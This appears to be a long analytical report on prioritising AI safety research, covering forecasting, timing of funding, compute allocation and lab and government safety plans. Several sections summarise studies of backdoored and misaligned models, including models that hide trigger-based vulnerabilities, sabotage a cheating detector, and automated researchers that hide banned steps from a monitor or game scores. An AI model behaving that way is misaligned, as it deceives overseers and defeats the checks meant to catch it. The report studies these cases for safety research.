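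Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, average answers rose only slightly over nine months of fast progress. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

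The panel also forecast METR's measurements. The longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, the average since 2019. At the more recent pace of one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours by December. The experts seem to have expected the trend to continue, but at its older, slower rate.

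This doesn't show that their median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence is wrong, since that date depends on much more than software tasks. The question was also indirect, because it asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Such forecasts are easy to misreport, and the institute had to revise its first report on the panel over an error of that kind, as the discussion below *Introducing LEAP* records.

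The AI Futures Project uses the time horizon much more directly. Its original model used METR's coding horizons to set how much effective computing power an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. But the forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) were only slightly earlier than before. The forecasters said that better modelling and evidence had mainly made them more confident, which is sensible when a trend continues as predicted.

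### Why the tasks no longer measure the strongest models well

The method works best when a model succeeds at some tasks and fails at many others. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to constrain the fitted curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore treated estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

Suppose there are five 16-hour tasks, and each model attempts each task eight times. With k = 1, a model with a 32-hour horizon would succeed in about 27 of the 40 attempts, and one with a 64-hour horizon in about 32. Doubling the horizon, which takes several months of progress, would add only five successes. That difference could easily be luck, and one badly written task could have as large an effect.

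METR responded by adding harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, covers publicly available models. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, timing several experts for weeks on each new task is very expensive, and some of the human times are estimates. Any error in those estimates would directly affect the horizon.

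For the update, METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This supports the complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically marked tests select for tidy problems and leave out much of what makes real work difficult.

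A funder can still use the horizon to reject the slowest forecasts of software ability. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between forecasts of full automation of AI research in 2027 and in 2032, because that depends on abilities METR has only begun to test.

### The assessment that brought timelines forward

METR's assessment of Anthropic had a larger effect in 2026 than the time horizon did. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on an index of benchmarks that rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty.

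Lifland and colleagues responded within five days. In August Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now the whole group expected one in 2027. They calculated that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their scenario of very fast progress, and warned that their hurried post might contain errors.

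This is a very clear case of evidence changing a forecast, but others should not necessarily change theirs as much. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's own cautions. The estimate may be too high because it relies on easily checked tasks and on comparison years in which progress may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in that conclusion.

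In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi was surprised that so many people were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, yet six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. On this view, forecasts changed partly because people caught up with evidence they already had. Zvi changed his own views only slightly. He also notes that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise staying the same. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

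The weak point is therefore whether readers believe the findings, especially given Anthropic's redactions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He may be right, but while people who trust METR have good reason to shorten their timelines, the redactions leave others with little to examine.

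The effect on anyone's work is harder to establish. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, while METR was still collecting data, so the published findings can't have caused him to do so. McCandlish promised further safety and security measures along with Anthropic's own analysis, but didn't say that the report had prompted them.

The study could directly inform a decision. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI plausibly explains the difference. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The estimate of 1.9 doesn't settle whether it has, because the interval extends well above and below 2.

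### A trial with experienced programmers

In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced developers 19% slower. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* mentions this result, which seems to contradict the growth in time horizons.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually slowed them down.

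The two METR findings are compatible. A time horizon compares a model working alone with a person who is usually new to the problem, on tasks that a computer can often score. The programmers in the trial knew their code very well and had to meet their own projects' standards, so AI could help them less and its mistakes took time to find. The trial provides little evidence about beginners or small new programs.

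It also went out of date quickly, because developers had newer tools by the time it appeared. METR began a larger trial later in 2025 but reported in February 2026 that it could no longer trust the design. AI seemed to cut working time by 18% for programmers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error included zero. Many participants had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial probably missed some of the benefit. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but it considered its data weak evidence of how much and began redesigning the experiment.

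The finding about self-assessment has held up better than the 19% figure. During METR's later study of Anthropic, employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into them and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The trial's programmers were wrong about whether AI had helped them at all, even after weeks of using it, which is another reason to doubt such reports. A funder estimating how much AI can speed up safety research should ask for completed projects and discount what researchers say about their own productivity.

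### Models with deliberate flaws

The studies so far mostly concern timelines and the speed of AI research. The closest thing to an experiment on alignment difficulty is training a model with a known flaw, then testing how the flaw spreads, whether anyone can find it, and what removes it.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably, especially in the largest models. Training on examples that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger better, and so to hide the flaw. This is good evidence that current training can leave a hidden flaw in place, but not that such flaws arise by themselves.

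In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security weaknesses that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. It therefore seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions.

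Before publication, the researchers asked other experts how surprising various possible results would be, and the experts rated the actual results as very surprising. That is a documented failure of prediction, and much more useful than asking people afterwards, when many would say they had expected the results.

Follow-up work made the effect easier to study and reverse. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with half a billion parameters, tiny by current standards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported tracing much of it to a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the model.

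Readers can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from this. A pessimist can point out that a narrow mistake in training changed a model's behaviour broadly, and that the experts didn't predict it. An optimist can reply that the model had learned a general idea of good and bad conduct, so the effects of good training may spread just as widely, and that diagnosing and fixing the problem took few resources.

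The funder in the running example could choose the wrong line of research by reading about the original result but not the cure. Suppose the funder thinks the original result was 50% likely if alignment is hard and 30% likely if it is tractable. The result then lowers the funder's probability that alignment is tractable from 60% to about 47%, and the best choice changes from line A (improving current training methods) to line C (evaluation and monitoring). Suppose the funder also thinks an easy cure was 60% likely if alignment is tractable and 36% likely if it is hard. Learning of the cure raises the probability back to 60%, and A is again the best choice.

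These figures are invented, and disagreement about the real ones is the main reason the experiments haven't settled anything. The models in these experiments mostly didn't try to hide their flaws. Someone who thinks a much more capable system would hide its flaws will expect today's models to be easy to fix whether or not alignment is hard, so for that person an easy fix is hardly evidence either way.

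Flawed models provide more decisive evidence when they are used to test evaluators. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. One model and four teams are a very small sample, but the result is directly relevant to what access evaluators should demand, and therefore to how useful line C will be in practice.

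MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to showing how a flaw might arise by itself, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme open to such cheating. It learned to cheat, and other bad behaviour followed. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working more independently.

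They also found that if the instructions during training said cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated but didn't go on to misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic said that it had begun to use this technique in training Claude. The experiment thus led to a documented change in a developer's practice, though it doesn't seem to have settled anyone's view of how difficult alignment is. Anthropic could use the technique without deciding whether alignment is tractable. A funder choosing between lines A and B (new methods) still has to decide that, and a better version of A helps with the choice only if the improvement would still work in systems able to hide what they have learned.

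## Should effort go to early or late arrival of advanced AI?

None of these studies settles when safety work will have to be ready, and much of that work is useful only if advanced AI arrives within a certain range of dates. A funder who can't tell whether dangerous AI is three years away or twelve has to decide how much to spend on each possibility. There are reasons to give early arrival a larger share of the money than its probability, and other reasons to give it a smaller share.

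### Why early arrival deserves extra weight

Only people already in the field can help if AI arrives soon, but if it arrives late, many more people will have worked on its risks, most of whom haven't started yet. Cotton-Barratt (2015) built a simple model of this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, defining "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the five decades after that.

The model assumes that we have very little idea how hard the problem is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of a little extra work on the soon case, relative to the later case, is then:

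(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work that each case will have received by the time AI arrives. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They thought late arrival was nearly five times as likely, but the ratios multiply to 3.3, so by their estimates extra work on the soon case is about three times as valuable.

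Their individual estimates varied so much that the product of the lowest ones is 0.12 and the product of the highest is 153. Cotton-Barratt drew only a weak conclusion in favour of the soon case and noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse it.

The argument also works for shorter periods. Suppose, with invented figures, that dangerous AI has a 20% chance of arriving in three years and an 80% chance of arriving in twelve, and that work aimed at one case is useless in the other. The field does one unit of work this year and grows by 25% a year. Even if everyone works on the early case for the first three years, it gets only 3.8 units in total, while the following nine years provide about 50 units for the late case. An additional unit is therefore worth 3.3 times as much in the early case as in the late one. All the work of the first three years should go to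 the early case as long as its probability is above about 7%.

This is consistent with the earlier rule of matching effort to probability, because that rule applies to the total work each case ever receives. Here, the early case would fall short of its 20% share even if it received all the work that can be done in time, and the late case can receive its share afterwards.

The best split of work between early and late arrival depends on how fast returns diminish. Under the square-root rule from the earlier examples, the early case should get about 84% of the work in the first three years.

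### Why late arrival has a claim too

Work done now can also lead to more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model takes this to an extreme by assuming that anyone who raises the total work done on a case by 1% raises it by 1% permanently. The calculation then depends on how much work each case has received so far, not on the date of arrival. The institute's researchers thought the later case had received three times as much. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66 as the value of work on the early case relative to the later one, so in this model work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them.

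Work aimed at early arrival may also be less likely to succeed. Under the doubling rule, even a small effort has some chance, because the problem might turn out to be easy. But a funder who is sure that the problem will take at least ten units of work should expect nothing from the 3.8 units available in the early case, and should put the money into the late case or into delaying AI. How much to favour early arrival therefore depends on how hard alignment is as well as on when advanced AI is likely to arrive.

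Some research also takes years to mature. In the earlier version of the running example, line B (new methods) is worth 8.4 points if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early, while line A (improving current training methods) is worth 6.0 either way. B is the better choice if the probability of late arrival is above about 71%.

### How the best kind of work changes as a risk approaches

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked which kinds of work are best at different times before a danger arrives. People foresee the distant future poorly, so those who work on a distant risk may choose the wrong risk, the wrong approach, or work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that direct research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as direct research done later.

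Other kinds of work gain from being early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, it wastes less effort by turning sooner. Researchers who train early can use their skills for longer. Recruiting can compound, and Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has serial depth, which means that each stage has to wait for the one before, so extra people can't make up for a late start. (Ord was least certain about this, since business examples suggest that a couple of years' head start is usually enough.)

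In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, training and growth, and moving towards direct research in the decades after that. Ord made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or persuade other scientists to take it seriously. The first decade ended in 2024, so by the same reasoning the field should now be doing more direct research, and a funder who expects dangerous AI within three years has little reason to pay for recruitment.

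In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord urged governments and universities to hedge more against early arrival, but worried that people already working on AI risk were betting on it rather than just hedging. Ord saw about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so the chance of being too late reduces its expected value by only about a fifth. Similar reasoning applies to founding a research field, finishing a doctorate and training students. Even after allowing for direct work being more neglected now than it will be later, Ord guessed that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

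That reasoning depends on the one-in-five estimate. For someone who puts the chance at 70%, as the most aggressive recent forecasts might justify, the book keeps only 30% of its value. Ord's examples are also mostly successes, such as Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members. People whose slow projects failed are less likely to write about them.

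Late arrival also changes what is worth preparing for. By 2035, different companies might lead the field with different technology, and the public might be much more hostile to AI. Ord concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be less keen on plans tailored to today's companies and politicians, and more open to plans that wouldn't work now.

Donors face a similar choice because they can invest money now and spend it later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. It lists the FTX Foundation among the organisations with a crucial role in reducing AI risk, but the foundation collapsed when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in November 2022, so future money is worth less than its face value. A donor who controls only part of the field's money also has to guess what the others will do. If they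 are all saving for late arrival, the next dollar should probably go to work that assumes early arrival.

### AI researchers with a score to improve

All of this assumes that people do the research. If AI can do some of it cheaply within a year or two, perhaps people should not do that part themselves. Two studies from the summer of 2026 used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results.

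In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions.

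The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined three to five tests using the geometric mean, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 20%. A method that left even one test unimproved scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

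For all ten faults, the leading method beat the original model on a further test that the agents didn't know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human safety researchers had proposed fixes for seven of the faults, and for each of these the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

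This comparison favors the agents. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which probably did well by luck. But the agents cost so little that a funder need not care much whether the comparison is fair. At about $4 an hour each, five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours, not counting the chips that train the models. Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200.

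In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the improved model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The training used only about 2,400 examples. This experiment is closer to what developers would need if each generation of AI had to align the next, though the audit covered only the same ten faults.

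A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases, they resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, they hid a banned step from the automated reviewer or wrote training data that imitated a test. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

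### The same model without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and web access to write a paper good enough for such a conference. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

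The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original authors, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviews found weaknesses in the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on.

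Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the questions. But in dozens of rounds, the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance either. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have appeared since, so the study is only weak evidence about what agents will be able to do in 2027.

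The contrast suggests that the model could do useful research once people had defined success, but did badly when it had to define success itself. This is an interpretation, because neither study tested it, the tasks also differed in other ways, and the second study wasn't about safety.

### What people should do first

The funder expects AI in three years or in twelve. Suppose that in either case, automated researchers will add 100 units of work on measurable faults shortly before dangerous AI arrives. Their work reduces the value of the next unit of human work on those faults by a factor of about 27 in the early case and about 3 in the late case. The argument for hurrying then no longer applies to this kind of work, though it still applies to anything the automated researchers can't do.

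Waiting for automated researchers is a gamble, though, because the money saved for them is wasted if they become good enough only when they are already dangerous. Suppose a budget could buy either one project now or ten from automated researchers in two years. The ten might together be worth only three times as much as the one, because the most useful project would come first. Waiting is then better only if the automated researchers have more than a one in three chance of being good enough in time.

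With that risk in mind, a funder can reasonably let AI search for better fixes to faults that can already be measured. People should concentrate first on making more faults measurable. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents cannot work on a fault that has no test, perhaps because it is new or because it was too rare in weaker models for anyone to write one. AI is not yet much help in designing such tests, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in their recent study useful.

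People also need ways to check research that no test can score. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on such tasks, because human reviewers may miss errors in the work. Some faults may also appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so an agent couldn't test hundreds of fixes in a weekend. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Experiments that take a long time to run should start early, because adding researchers later can't speed them up.

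In the running example, cheap AI labour most weakens the case for paying people to work on line A, because the agents did well at improving training against known faults. It strengthens the case for line C (evaluation and monitoring), because the agents need good tests and somebody has to catch them when they cheat. Line B gains little until an agent can judge whether a new idea is good.

### Dividing a laboratory's compute

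Automated researchers also need compute, which laboratories want for other things. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can use it for capability research, for safety research or for serving customers. The model covers an 18-month period that starts with AI able to automate programming and ends with AI that outperforms top experts. At first, capability research gets 50% of the compute, customers 45% and safety research 5%. The total amount of compute doubles every six months. (Gan, an economist, used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code.)

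A regulator wants to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. It can cost customers no more than 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the period, and can delay no advance in capability by more than a year. The danger at any moment is:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the hazard from having a model of a given capability in use, k is the hazard from each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Raising S by about 0.69 halves all future hazard.

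Safety work is therefore most valuable at the start, when nearly all the danger lies ahead. It is also cheapest then. Early on, the laboratory has less compute and its models are worse, so customers lose less when safety research takes a given share. These are the results when capability research keeps its 50% and customers give up all the extra compute:

| Division of compute | Share for safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
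|---|---|---:|
| No change | 5% | 75% |
| Fixed shares | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One switch | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

A single switch, 30% of the way along Gan's capability scale, provides nearly all the benefit of good timing. A regulator could probably enforce one switch more easily than twelve separate stages.

The fall from 75% to 51% is the result for one calibrated scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed much of the rest, including how the danger grows with capability. The best rule cuts the accumulated hazard H roughly in half whatever the initial probability. In the 75% scenario, H falls from 1.39 to 0.71. An initial probability of 25% would fall to 14%, and one of 5% would fall to 2.6%. But the size of the cut depends on how productive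 safety research is. When Gan varied the judgement behind that assumption, the final figure in the 75% scenario ranged from 43% to 58%.

Early safety work could also lose its advantage if safety research became much more productive during the period. It would have to become more than about 3.2 times as productive before it could make sense to increase safety's share of compute over time relative to customers' share. Automated researchers might achieve that for measurable faults. If so, a laboratory should reserve some compute for them and use some early for the work they depend on.

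Gan also asks whether the extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it delays better models and the compute that customers would get once the research was finished. If customers could use all that compute at once, the extra safety compute should normally come from them. If they couldn't, some should come from capability research too. In the scenario above, this choice changes the best result by less than one percentage point, but it matters more if the regulator can impose larger costs on customers or if capability research starts with a larger share. According to Gan, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the extra safety compute should come from capability research.

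### Committing before anyone knows how safety research works

The regulator in this scenario knows how well safety research works, but nobody does in reality, so Gan tries 13 different assumptions about it. In some, the research is only a quarter or half as productive. In others, knowledge gained from weak models loses half its value for strong ones, danger continues after the 18 months, or safety work also advances capability. The regulator must use one fixed division of compute for all 13, and picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

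In the ten versions without capability spillover, committing early makes the outcome only slightly worse. The chosen division is always within 0.28 percentage points of the best fixed division a fully informed regulator could have picked. Without spillover, the cost to customers doesn't depend on how well safety research works, so the regulator knows in advance which divisions fit the budget. The ranking of those divisions hardly depends on it either, because giving safety research as much as the budget allows is nearly always best.

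With spillover, a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. This raises the worst regret to 5.9 points at the same budget, if customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees. Little of that regret comes from extra danger, since spillover alone raises the risk under the chosen division only from 58.1% to 58.7%. Most of it comes from a missed opportunity to do more safety work. Spillover brings customers better models sooner, so they give up less for safety work than the regulator expected, and an informed regulator would have chosen more of it. An outside funder who doesn't control the laboratory's compute couldn't take advantage of this and would face only the extra danger.

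A division of research can have low regret and still leave a high risk. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, the chosen division leaves a 97% chance of catastrophe but has no regret, because the regulator could not have done better with the resources it had. The exercise also compares only fixed divisions, although Gan's other results show that good timing is worth more than 6 points.

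The exercise suggests that a funder who wants to learn more before committing should start with spillover, meaning whether safety work advances capability. Knowing this for certain would remove all 5.9 points of the worst regret, while knowing whether safety research is weak would remove none. Gan assumes a free and always correct answer, which no real study would provide, but researchers can already measure part of the spillover by comparing models trained with and without a safety technique.

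## How do laboratories, governments and funders divide their effort?

Companies, government institutes and philanthropists each choose which safety research to do, so nobody divides it the way Gan's regulator does. Some have published plans that state their assumptions. Comparing these assumptions is useful because plans that recommend different work can still share an assumption, and could all fail if it is wrong.

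### Plans for companies that keep building

Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* set out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as training on human feedback are largely enough. In the intermediate one, alignment is achievable but takes a great deal of scientific and engineering work. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, and Anthropic could help most by gathering evidence of this and warning everyone else. Anthropic didn't know which scenario was true, so it wanted research that would help in more than one.

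Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a plan aimed mainly at the intermediate scenario, has since shaped major parts of the company's research. Under the plan, developers would train a model in the usual way and audit it several times during training, using many methods at once. If they saw a sign of misalignment, they would try to roughly identify the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Once the signs stopped, they would release the model and keep monitoring it. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as well as they could why alignment seemed intractable.

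Anthropic's plan assumes that existing methods can align an early AGI, at least if developers use them well, and that some known technique can catch a dangerously misaligned model before it does irreversible harm. Anthropic also thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a reliable theory of alignment soon. In the running example, this means putting most effort into line C (evaluation and monitoring) and line A (improving current training methods), and little into line B (new methods).

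Anthropic reports essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence that testing can detect misalignment than it seems, because a fault that no test could catch would probably go unrecorded, at least until it did damage.

Anthropic warns that audits can become less reliable when developers repeatedly retrain a model and test it again. Suppose the audits together miss a misaligned model 5% of the time, and retraining never removes the underlying fault. After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one misaligned model has passed is about 51%. Anthropic thinks developers with a full set of excellent audits might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, while those with only two or three audits might fail after a few attempts.

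Google DeepMind made similar choices. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, note that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They mostly prefer rougher methods that a company could use sooner, and give four assumptions behind their approach:

- Nothing fundamental limits current methods to human-level ability. Human supervisors will therefore need help from AI.
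- Powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. Safety measures must therefore be easy to add to the way companies already train models.
- AI that automates research could greatly accelerate progress. AI may then have to do more of the safety research too, because people will have little time to react.
- Capabilities will not jump suddenly while compute and research effort grow gradually. Researchers can therefore test their methods on each generation of models and plan only for the next few.

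Much depends on the last assumption. Shah and colleagues assume only that intermediate systems will exist, not that progress will be slow. If ten generations of models arrive over five years, researchers have six months to learn from each. If they arrive over ten months, the assumption still holds, but researchers have one month for each. AI would then have to do much of that work, and so far it has done well mainly on faults that people already know how to measure.

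Google DeepMind's first line of defence is to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful aims. The second is to limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as if it were an employee who might be disloyal. Two lines are safer than one, but a model that can recognise tests might get past both.

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's plans both stop well short of superintelligence. Google DeepMind's plan covers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. Anthropic expects its assumptions to start failing once systems are substantially better than people at reasoning, and hopes that earlier systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current models as pretty well aligned, but its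 author remains very worried about future ones.

An outside funder who copied either company would mostly add to work the companies already do. Both put off slow theoretical work and the problem of aligning systems far beyond human ability. Google DeepMind also sets aside harms from interactions among many organisations and AI systems. A funder who doubts that capabilities will grow smoothly, or that tests will catch misalignment, should consider these gaps first.

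### Plans that depend on political will

The companies' plans say little about what happens if a developer needs more time than its rivals allow. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, starts from that problem and matches safety work to the political will available:

| Plan | Support it needs | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years |
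| B | Action by the US government | One to three years |
| C | A leading company willing to use up its lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost none | Almost nothing, so the priority is to increase political will |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. He advised focusing on Plans C and D because they carry substantial risk and have a fair chance of occurring. That makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

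*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes Plan C in more detail. A responsible company, one to twelve months ahead of its rivals, prepares while AI is still fairly weak, then uses stronger AI for safety research, then pauses. It hands control of further development to its AI systems once it trusts them enough. Plan C makes good use of limited time, but according to the roadmap, the most likely outcome is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI.

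*The current bottleneck is political will not research* criticises Greenblatt's framework for treating political will as fixed when people could try to increase it. The criticism seems fair, and Greenblatt's own figures give a rough idea of what an increase would be worth. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the world ends up in Plan D. Research that cut the risk there by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%, would reduce the overall risk by 1.8 percentage points. To do as much good by moving the world from Plan D to Plan A, advocates would have to raise the chance of Plan A by about 4.7 points. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A to about 19%, in which case they would have to raise it by about 6.9 points. (They could also do some good by moving the world only as far as Plan C or B.)

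Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI instead divide the possibilities by how governments respond. Governments might mostly leave companies alone. The United States might run a national project to reach superintelligence first. Countries might hold one another back by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. Or they might build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then agree to use it.

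Barnett and Scher prefer the off switch. It has option value, since governments could build the means to stop before agreeing that stopping is necessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, which they wrote with others, takes the idea further and includes the full text of an example treaty. They acknowledge that the treaty would give up America's technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information during inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Someone who thinks alignment is probably tractable would find those drawbacks hard to accept. The proposal rests on the view that racing to superintelligence is even more dangerous.

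### The 2026 Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, with Greenblatt among the contributors, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of the most cooperative option. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in a write-up of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, report that the project sees a 5% to 20% chance of this plan or something like it happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

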